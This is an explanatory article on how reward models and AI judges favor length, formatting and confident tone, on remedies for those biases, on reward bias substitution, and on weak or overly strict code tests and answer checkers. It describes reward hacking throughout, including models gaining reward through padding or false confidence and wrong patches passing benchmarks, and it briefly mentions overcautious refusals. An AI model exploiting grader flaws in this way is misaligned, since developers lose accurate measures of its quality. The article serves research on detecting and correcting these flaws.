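tolerance > shrink factor × sensitivity × √(2 ÷ chance of exceeding the tolerance)

With a tolerance of 0.5, a 1% chance of exceeding it and an invented sensitivity of 0.2, the shrink factor must be below 0.18. If the center is 5, scores of 8 and 4 become about 5.5 and 4.8. This reduces the effects of formatting and quality on the scores in the same proportion. If the 8 belonged to a polished wrong answer and the 4 to a plain correct one, the wrong answer would still score higher.

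The noise doesn't correct the order either. The proof allows any amount of noise up to a maximum, and Feuer and colleagues note that adding less preserves more of the original information. At their settings, the maximum is under 0.02 points per score.

The paper reports a test of the method on Arena-Hard with four judges, in which the new scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. A high correlation shows that the method preserved the ranking, including any bias in it. The abstract gives a tolerance of 0.5, but the description of the experiments gives 0.05, which is a much stricter guarantee.

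The guarantee applies only to one judge, one fixed batch, and the kinds of change that the developer measured, or others with no larger typical effect. It can fail if the developer tests too few changes and underestimates the sensitivity. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. Their definition covers a change to a single answer in the batch, so the guarantee wouldn't extend to a model that had learned to polish every answer.

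## Training experiments that remove length from the reward

To stop a model in training from gaining reward by writing more, a developer has to change the reward or how the model learns from it, which adjusting a leaderboard doesn't do. Success can mean shorter answers, higher win rates or more correct answers, and showing one of these does not establish the others.

### How much of the reward came from length

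Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama 7B with ordinary RLHF on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with a better and a worse reply, both written to instruction by a model. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band.

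| Preferences | Average tokens before and after | Share of the reward gain that remains at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% |

Stack's answers were already close to the length limit, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In three settings, the resulting models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, against 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the real reward models. Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models judged the comparisons, and these raters may favor length. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because the length-only model for WebGPT wrote answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer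 answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%.

Human judges only slightly preferred longer answers. In WebGPT, they chose the longer answer 56% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced the correlation to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward failed on both WebGPT and Stack, because the reward no longer rose during training.

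### Separate outputs for quality and length

The method in *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model one output for quality and another for length:

1. The sum of the two outputs has to predict which answer people preferred.
2. Training pushes the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to.
3. A further term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features.
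4. The developer discards the length output and trains the answering model on the quality output alone.

With the default settings, the reward model minimizes this sum, where the correlation terms apply to both preferred and rejected answers:

loss = preference errors + |correlation of quality output with length| − correlation of length output with length + overlap between the outputs

The length output can account for the part of people's verdicts that length explains, so the quality output doesn't have to. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%.

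The near-zero correlation overstates how well the method worked. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality output matched their choice 45.4% of the time, which is better than the ordinary reward model's 39.3% but below the 50% expected by chance. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the quality output scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation probably doesn't reveal this because it pools answers to different questions, whereas each preference judgment is between two answers to the same question.

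ODIN still improved the trained models. In comparisons by GPT-4, models trained with ODIN scored higher than other models whose answers had the same average length, as long as that average was at least 210 tokens. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN models' answers at each of three lengths. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during training also helped, but less than ODIN did.

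### Length in direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. In effect, each answer gets an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original)

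The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm makes the implicit reward a sum over tokens, which can grow with length. If every token contributes 0.02, a 50-token answer scores 1 and a 200-token answer scores 4.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a small preference for longer answers in the data became a large one in the trained model. In their conversation data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long. Length had little or no effect on the implicit reward for answers in the training data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward for the trained model's own answers. A check on the original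 data would therefore have missed the problem.

Their remedy adds a length term to the probability that DPO assigns to the human verdict:

P(preferred answer wins) = logistic(difference in implicit reward + α × difference in length)

Both differences are the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's. The length term has a plus sign, even though the method penalizes length, because the goal of training is now the human reward minus α for every token. For the model that best meets this goal, the human reward equals the implicit reward plus α times the length, plus a constant that cancels out when two answers are compared. Length therefore accounts for part of the verdict, so the model has less to learn from that verdict.

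Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training the implicit rewards are zero, so the formula gives 73% instead of 50%, and the pair's initial gradient is about half as large as in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the formula gives 27%, and the gradient is about one and a half times as large.

At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing their win rates as judged by GPT-4. The paper's headline improvement of up to 20% comes from comparing the penalized models with unpenalized models that wrote equally short answers only because a high β had kept them close to the original model.

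Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the frozen copy and replaced the sum with an average:

P(preferred answer wins) = logistic(β × difference in average log-probability per token − γ)

The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer must lead. Averaging matters because log-probabilities are negative, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. If the tokens in two answers average −1, an answer of 200 tokens totals −200 and one of 50 tokens totals −50. When people preferred the longer answer, training on totals would have to raise its per-token average above −0.25 to put it ahead. Without averaging, Mistral 7B produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 11.9% instead of 21.5%.

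The SimPO results are stronger evidence that the method raises win rates than that it shortens answers. Llama 3 8B's answers were about as long after SimPO as after DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was 44.7% with SimPO and 40.3% with DPO. After SimPO, Gemma 2 9B's answers were 17% longer than before training, and its length-controlled win rate had risen from 51.1% to 72.4%.

Increasing the margin raised win rates at first and then lowered them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that the margin makes training keep favoring the preferred answer after it has become the more probable one, whether or not it is factually grounded. If raters preferred a confident mistake, averaging over tokens would not correct it.

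### Reward models that overcorrect

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length by carefully selecting their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four such models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each question in GsM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether it was given the shorter or the wordier version.

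The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct answers were shorter but usually chose them when they were wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often chose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested similarly marked down padding.

The reward models also favored confident wording. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Training against them would reward a model for not expressing uncertainty.

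To reduce such biases without retraining, Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal activations just before it turned them into a score:

1. Collect pairs of answers that differ in the unwanted feature, such as wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions.
2. Record the final activations for each answer, a long list of numbers called h.
3. Subtract the average h of the concise answers from that of the wordy ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives the bias direction, p.
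4. For every new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p.

edited h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far h extends along the bias direction, and α sets how much of that part to remove. As a made-up example, if α = 1, h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

On a benchmark with unrelated questions, the edit reduced the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models that had overcorrected, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as intended. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also weakened the bias against hedging and, in three of the models, the preference for certain answer positions.

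The same treatment worked less well on reward models' preference for agreement with the user. On questions that the models answered correctly on their own, a user's wrong suggestion led them to prefer the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also class reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to this treatment, because style is entangled with content.

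In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affected a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies length and formatting separately from correctness. They then reweighted the pairs and retrained the reward model, Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer with more length or formatting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
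|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The wrong one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The reward model relied much less on style but became no better at recognizing the correct answer when the answers had the same style. The weights were chosen to improve results on this benchmark, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a separate one. The experiment tested only the reward model, not what an answering model would learn from the new scores.

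### Beyond simple correlations and penalties

A correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If a reward rises until an answer reaches 300 words and falls after that, the correlation can be zero even though length matters a great deal. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore try to minimize *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship:

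goal = information about the answers in the verdict − λ × information about length in the verdict

The constant λ sets the balance between learning preferences and removing the bias. Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so a small classifier uses the reward model's activations to predict which of two answers is longer. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while making the classifier's task harder, and the classifier adapts as the reward model changes.

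On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, though that was the lowest correlation among the methods compared. Responses from the trained Llama 3.1 8B averaged 679 tokens on Arena-Hard, compared with 754 for the baseline. They won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline's responses, with a large Qwen model as the judge. The method also reduced a bias toward bold type. After Li and colleagues added a few training pairs that falsely favored bold type (0.7% of the total), an ordinary reward model chose the bold version of an identical text 89% of the time. With their method, the figure was 51%.

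Even with an accurate reward model, a length bonus can reward the wrong answers. In the kind of training that Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, use, a model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Answers that score above the group's average become more probable, and the rest become less probable. An invented group of four shows how a bonus interferes:

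| Answer | Quality score | Score with a bonus of 1 for the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| C (short) | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.25 |

The bonus lifts C above the average and raises the average past B, whose own score hasn't changed. When Weng and colleagues applied an existing length-control method to stored answers with finely graded scores, 11.7% of the answers crossed the average in this way. With pass-or-fail scores, only 0.3% did.

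The paper's own method first uses quality alone to decide which answers are above average, then gives a bonus only to those that are shorter than that group's average. The bonus is larger when the answers in the group are close in quality. Qwen3-4B's responses, including its reasoning, averaged 2,845 tokens with this method and 4,207 with training on quality alone, while its average benchmark score was about the same (32.3 and 32.0). Two existing methods shortened responses by a similar amount but lost about a quarter of the improvement from training.

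### Tests of correctness

Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measured whether answers became more correct. Several later experiments did, and the changes were mostly small. In the table, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ODIN is compared with a model trained with an ordinary reward model to the same average length.

| Remedy | Test | Comparison | With the remedy |
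|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | MMLU | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| ODIN | TruthfulQA | 33.9% | 34.6% |
| Removing the length direction, best of 64 answers | GSM8K | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| Mutual information, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 84.8% |
| Mutual information, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| Penalty of 0.001 per token, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 76.0% |
| Penalty of 0.001 per token, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 72.3% | 65.1% |

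The result for removing the length direction comes from choosing among finished answers, so no model had a chance to exploit the edited reward.

Li and colleagues report a larger benefit. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, but about three quarters of that rise came from one trivia test, where accuracy went from 32.6% to 55.9%. The other eight tests improved by 0.9 points on average, and accuracy on one of them, a reading test, fell by 4.5 points.

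The plain length penalty did the most harm of the methods in the table, possibly because it discouraged steps that the model needed to reach the right answer. But the same penalty raised average accuracy by 0.9 points for a different starting model. A penalty can also strengthen another bias, as in an experiment in the next section where one increased overconfidence.

Meng and colleagues found that preference training, including SimPO, generally lowered accuracy on GSM8K but raised it on TruthfulQA. They suggest that training can widen the probability gap between two answers without making the preferred one more probable. This is especially harmful in math, where a one-token change, such as "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5", can make a correct answer wrong.

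Weng and colleagues did not test factual correctness, but their instruction-following results are a reason not to rely on average scores. Training GLM-4.7-Flash on quality alone raised its score on hard chat prompts from 28.3 to 60.2 but lowered its instruction-following score from 53.0 to 40.1. Adding length control shortened the answers and preserved most of the gain on chat prompts, with a score of 59.3, but instruction following remained low at 39.0.

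## Theory and experiments on whether correcting one cue shifts reliance to another

Most of the training experiments above checked whether answers got shorter and whether judges still liked them, but few looked for new faults. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one cue can move the problem to another, because a reward model usually relies on several correlated cues. They call this *reward bias substitution*. If a developer removes length from the reward, the model being trained can still raise its score through the remaining cues, such as a confident tone.

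### Fixed answers and the trained model's answers

Developers usually design and test a correction on a fixed set of answers. A simple correction uses a regression over those answers to estimate how much reward comes with each extra unit of length, then subtracts it:

corrected reward = reward − length coefficient × length

Repeating the regression on the same answers gives a length coefficient of exactly zero, so the correction always passes that test. Training then produces different answers, in which length, tone and correctness may be correlated differently.

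Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward.

| True quality | Other surface cues unchanged | Another surface cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their main theorem is that no score calculated only from the fixed answers, such as ranking accuracy or the correlation between reward and length, can separate success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every fixed answer.

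The proof holds the fixed answers, the reward and the correction constant and changes only the model that the developer is about to train. The test doesn't use that model, so every score stays the same. But the effect of training on features depends on how they occur together in the model's answers, so the outcome can differ.

### A two-cue example

This example adapts the one in the proof. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and correctness, each measured in standard deviations, and only correctness counts as true quality. The correction removes length from the reward. In this simplified model, training raises each feature's average by that feature's weight in the reward, plus every other feature's weight times the correlation between the two features in the starting model's answers. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated.

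In starting model C, longer answers hedge more (a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence) and are somewhat more often right (0.3 between length and correctness). Under the original reward, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and correctness by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Without length in the reward, both rise by 1, so the correction leaves confidence 0.5 higher and correctness 0.3 lower than under the original reward.

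| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Effect on confidence | Effect on correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correction shortens answers by the same amount in all four cases, so checking length after training wouldn't separate them either.

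"Substitution" is a slightly misleading name for what happens to model C, since the reward gives confidence the same weight before and after the correction. Confidence rises because the reward for length had been keeping it low. Lamparth and colleagues also count any change in another cue as substitution, including a fall. In their published proof, the two cues are positively correlated, so the second cue becomes weaker in the case they label harmful substitution. Reversing the sign of the correlation, as in the table, gives the case that would worry a developer, in which the second cue becomes stronger. The theorem holds for either sign.

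The proof applies only when the answers are fixed and differ from the starting model's own. If the answers come from that model, a developer can reweight them to estimate the result of training, but the estimate is unreliable when training favors answers the model rarely wrote before.

Tests on fixed answers are still useful. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from choosing the best of many answers and 0.61 with results from training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a scorer can already be badly wrong about answers close to the starting model's. A test on fixed answers could catch such errors.

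A second theorem shows that it would be enough to measure true quality and every other surface cue in the answers of both trained models. This is close to true by definition, because those measurements determine the cell of the classification table. It is also hard to do, since the developer needs gold labels and a complete list of surface cues.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for 600 steps against a reward model from the Skywork-V2 series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting, each with a different random seed.

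| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated on open questions | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUC is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Before any training, the model had 56% accuracy and 81% confidence on the open questions, so training without the penalty did no damage. The penalty would have looked successful to a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy.

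The length penalty evidently caused the harm, but the role of confidence is less clear. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the widening gap between them comes from the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues expected confidence to rise because hedging lowers reward models' scores and a length penalty also discourages it. But they didn't test whether the reward for the trained models' answers depended more on confidence, and they didn't count refusals.

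A length penalty can also lower accuracy without involving another cue. *Think Twice* (2026) analyzes a reward of 1 for a short correct answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If 12 of 16 answers are correct and half of those are long, the average reward is 0.56. The long correct answers receive less than this average, so training makes them less probable. Lamparth and colleagues used a different penalty, but it could also have discouraged good answers for being long.

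The result also needs replicating, because the 95% confidence interval for open-question accuracy with the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the drop with the weaker penalty was not significant. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, is the closest thing to a replication. It used the same form of penalty with three other models and a different reward model, and win rates still declined late in training. That team attributed the decline to overcautious refusals, but gave only examples and didn't compare how often such refusals occurred with and without the penalty.

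### Published corrections, retested

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the correction.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all the answers and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval's prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model is used to compare, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

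In length-controlled comparisons, answers chosen with the correction did significantly worse than those chosen without it for two reward models, better for two and about the same for one. These differences were small, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On GSM8K, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes the length direction from a reward model's activations. It won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with four reward models but 46.2% with the fifth. Three of the five people who ran the retest had helped develop this correction, and the group left the competing one at its default strength. The retest shows that a correction can pass its own test and still make selection worse, but the group measured no cue besides length, so the results can't show whether reliance moved to another cue.

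Training can magnify a small error in the correction. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) started with a reward that favored short answers. This preference was partly justified, because 92% of the shortest tenth of answers were correct, compared with 14% of those that reached the length limit. With the weakest correction for length, training shortened answers by 35.2%. With three progressively stronger corrections, it shortened them by 4.2%, lengthened them by 12.8% and lengthened them by 33.6%. Accuracy also changed, but these runs can't show how the change in length affected it.

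Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training. None reported enough to certify success:

- Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, including the two corrections from the retest.
- Twelve, including ODIN, reported better answers after training or selection but didn't track a full list of other cues.
- Thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the resulting answers.

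None of the studies measured confidence in the answers that training or selection produced. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean the corrections failed.

One of the five is the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO. Park and colleagues found no significant change in win rates, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that one drop, from about 56% to 45% on a summarization task, was significant.

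### Shortcuts in image classification

Researchers who train image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. They call a misleading cue a *shortcut*. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, because each shape always appeared in the same two corners during training. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one shortcut could make it rely more on another.

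*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified classifier that adds up evidence to explain how correcting one cue can shift reliance to another. Suppose the subject of a photo contributes 2 points toward the right label, the background 1 point and a nearby object 2.5 points. If the background or the object is misleading, its points count against the right label instead. The classifier is correct if the total is positive.

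| Photo | Total before | Total after the classifier learns to ignore the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts misleading | 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Only the nearby object misleading | 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The correction changes the answer for the second photo from right to wrong because the background had been offsetting the misleading object. The remaining shortcut has the same weight as before, as confidence did in the two-cue example. Alavi's image experiments with neural networks showed the predicted pattern.

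According to the same theory, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of photos, and only enough shortcuts need to be removed for the subject to outweigh those that remain. A partial correction can therefore be worth making. This guarantee doesn't extend to RLHF, because it applies to classifiers labeling existing photos, and a language model writes new answers during training.

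According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the usual tests confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts but not that it relies on meaningful features instead. Testing has this weakness in both fields.

### Recommended tests for a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction should:

1. Train a model on the corrected reward and another on the original, or at least use both rewards to choose among many answers.
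2. Measure the quality of the resulting answers with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily).
3. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from another family.
4. Measure the correlation between reward and length within each prompt as well as across all prompts.
5. Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model.
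6. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them beats no correction at all, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information.

In the paper's own training experiment, the half-strength penalty didn't improve accuracy. This may mean that information was lost, but one intermediate setting isn't enough to tell.

Passing these tests would rule out substitution only among the cues measured, and there could be many others. Lamparth and colleagues describe a separate audit of the same Skywork reward model, which found that the model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

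Existing correlations also don't reliably predict which cue will change. In the training experiment, penalizing length had no significant effect on how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, although a correlation between shorter responses and endorsement suggested that the penalty might increase sycophancy. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for model and prompt.

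The recommended measurements are also averages. If a correction made half of a model's answers overconfident and the other half too hesitant, average confidence might not change.

### Human graders

The theorem doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies to reward models trained on human verdicts. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024) found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. If a developer corrected such verdicts only for length, a model trained on them could still gain approval by sounding confident.

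When people grade a fixed set of answers, the answers can't shift toward another cue through training. A rater told to ignore length might still start paying more attention to tone, but the theory doesn't cover changes in the grader. An experimenter could test for such a change by varying length and tone separately and checking whether a warning about length widens the presentation gap for tone.

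## Program tests and formal proofs as replacements for graders

After a correction for length or tone, a grader or reward model still reads the answer, so other cues can affect the score. For some tasks, a developer can instead use a program that runs the answer as code, compares its final result with a key, or checks it as a formal proof. A confident tone or a famous author does not affect these checks. The verdict then depends on the tests, the key or the formal statement, which people can get wrong.

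### Running code against tests

Grading code with tests takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the tests in advance. Each one pairs an input with the output that a correct program should produce.
2. The grading program runs the submitted code on every input.
3. It compares each output with the expected one.
4. It accepts the code if all the outputs match.

The function below should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found the same mistake in a program written by ChatGPT.

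```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line sorts the shared elements, but the third turns them back into a set, and Python sets don't preserve order. Small numbers often come out in the right order by luck.

| Input | Correct output | Function's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] | Pass |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | Pass |
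| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | Pass |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] | Fail |

ChatGPT's program passed the first three tests, which come from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. Liu and colleagues added the fourth as part of EvalPlus, a system that generates extra tests. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per task, a program altered them to make many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

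Most of those tests were redundant. A selection of about 16 per task gave GPT-4 nearly the same score, 78.0%. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One rejected December 31 as a date because of missing brackets, so a test that took its expected output from that solution would fail a correct program.

### Wrong patches that pass

Newer benchmarks use whole software projects. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request and the project's code as it stood at the time. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grading program applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. At least one of these tests failed before the fix and must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that experts screened.

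Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches from three tools failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Such a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. They inspected 77 of these patches and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong, and they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

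One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain option was off, SymPy rejected some points for having imaginary coordinates when they had none. The patch skipped the check whenever that option was off, so SymPy accepted those points but also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more errors by having language models write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) strengthened the tests for only 10 tasks, but those tests and a correction to how SWE-bench reads test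 results together changed 11 of 45 rankings.

Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable. In one task, 25 patches passed along a database password without converting it to text, which fails if the password is stored as a number. The original test tried only a text password. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so developers could reasonably disagree about whether these patches are wrong. In a similar project, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two people reviewed 15 patches that had passed their tests but that language models had labeled wrong. One agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12.

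### Tests that are too strict

A test can also reject correct work, usually because it requires a detail that the task never mentioned. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. The faults included overly strict tests and task descriptions that left out requirements. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to an AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to engineers. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

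Audits differ on whether checks more often accept incorrect work or reject correct work. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official checks of six benchmarks for AI agents and found that most errors were on the lenient side. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, 33 of 146 checks rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that nearly did the right thing. In another 24, an agent that did nothing passed the part of the check that compares databases. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found the opposite in its own benchmark for restoring old software. Of 28 defects in its checks, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work.

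The auditors' search methods probably explain part of this. *Veritas* built faulty outputs and tried to get them accepted, which exposes lenient checks. OpenAI started partly from records of models' failures, where overly strict tests are easier to spot. To measure both error rates, developers have to run known correct and known incorrect programs through their tests, as they would with any other grader.

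### Matching a final answer by rule

For math and other questions with short answers, a program can compare the final answer with a key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. The program extracts the final answer from the response, for example from a box that the prompt told the model to use.
2. It puts the answer into a standard form.
3. It compares the result with the key, using text rules, a numerical tolerance or algebra.

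A program that matches answers to a key by rule might accept "0.5" and "2/4" for a key of 1/2 but reject "one half". According to *TinyV* (2025), ordinary words in the response or the key are the main cause of these false rejections. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that false rejections become more frequent as the answering models get stronger. Matching by rule therefore prevents a wrong answer from passing because it sounds confident, but two responses with the same content can still get different verdicts because of their format.

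A judge that reads the answer alongside the answer key avoids many false rejections, but its verdict can again depend on surface cues. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, language-model checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training. *TinyV* keeps the rules and adds a small language model to recover correct answers that the rules reject.

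Neither kind of matching checks the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right number through two canceling mistakes gets full credit. Catching those mistakes requires checking the individual steps.

### Training with verifiable rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program replaces the reward model and gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. As in Weng and colleagues' experiments, training favors responses whose rewards are above the average for their group, which consists of responses to the same question.

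*Checking the Checkers* shows how the program's errors affect this. The expected reward depends on false acceptance and discrimination in the same way as a model's published score, with correctness counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average removes false acceptance, because it adds the same amount to every response:

expected advantage = discrimination × (correctness − average correctness in the group)

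Suppose the program accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its discrimination is 60 points. If half the group is correct, a correct answer has an expected advantage of 0.3, compared with 0.5 under a program that makes no errors, so the model still learns in the right direction but more slowly.

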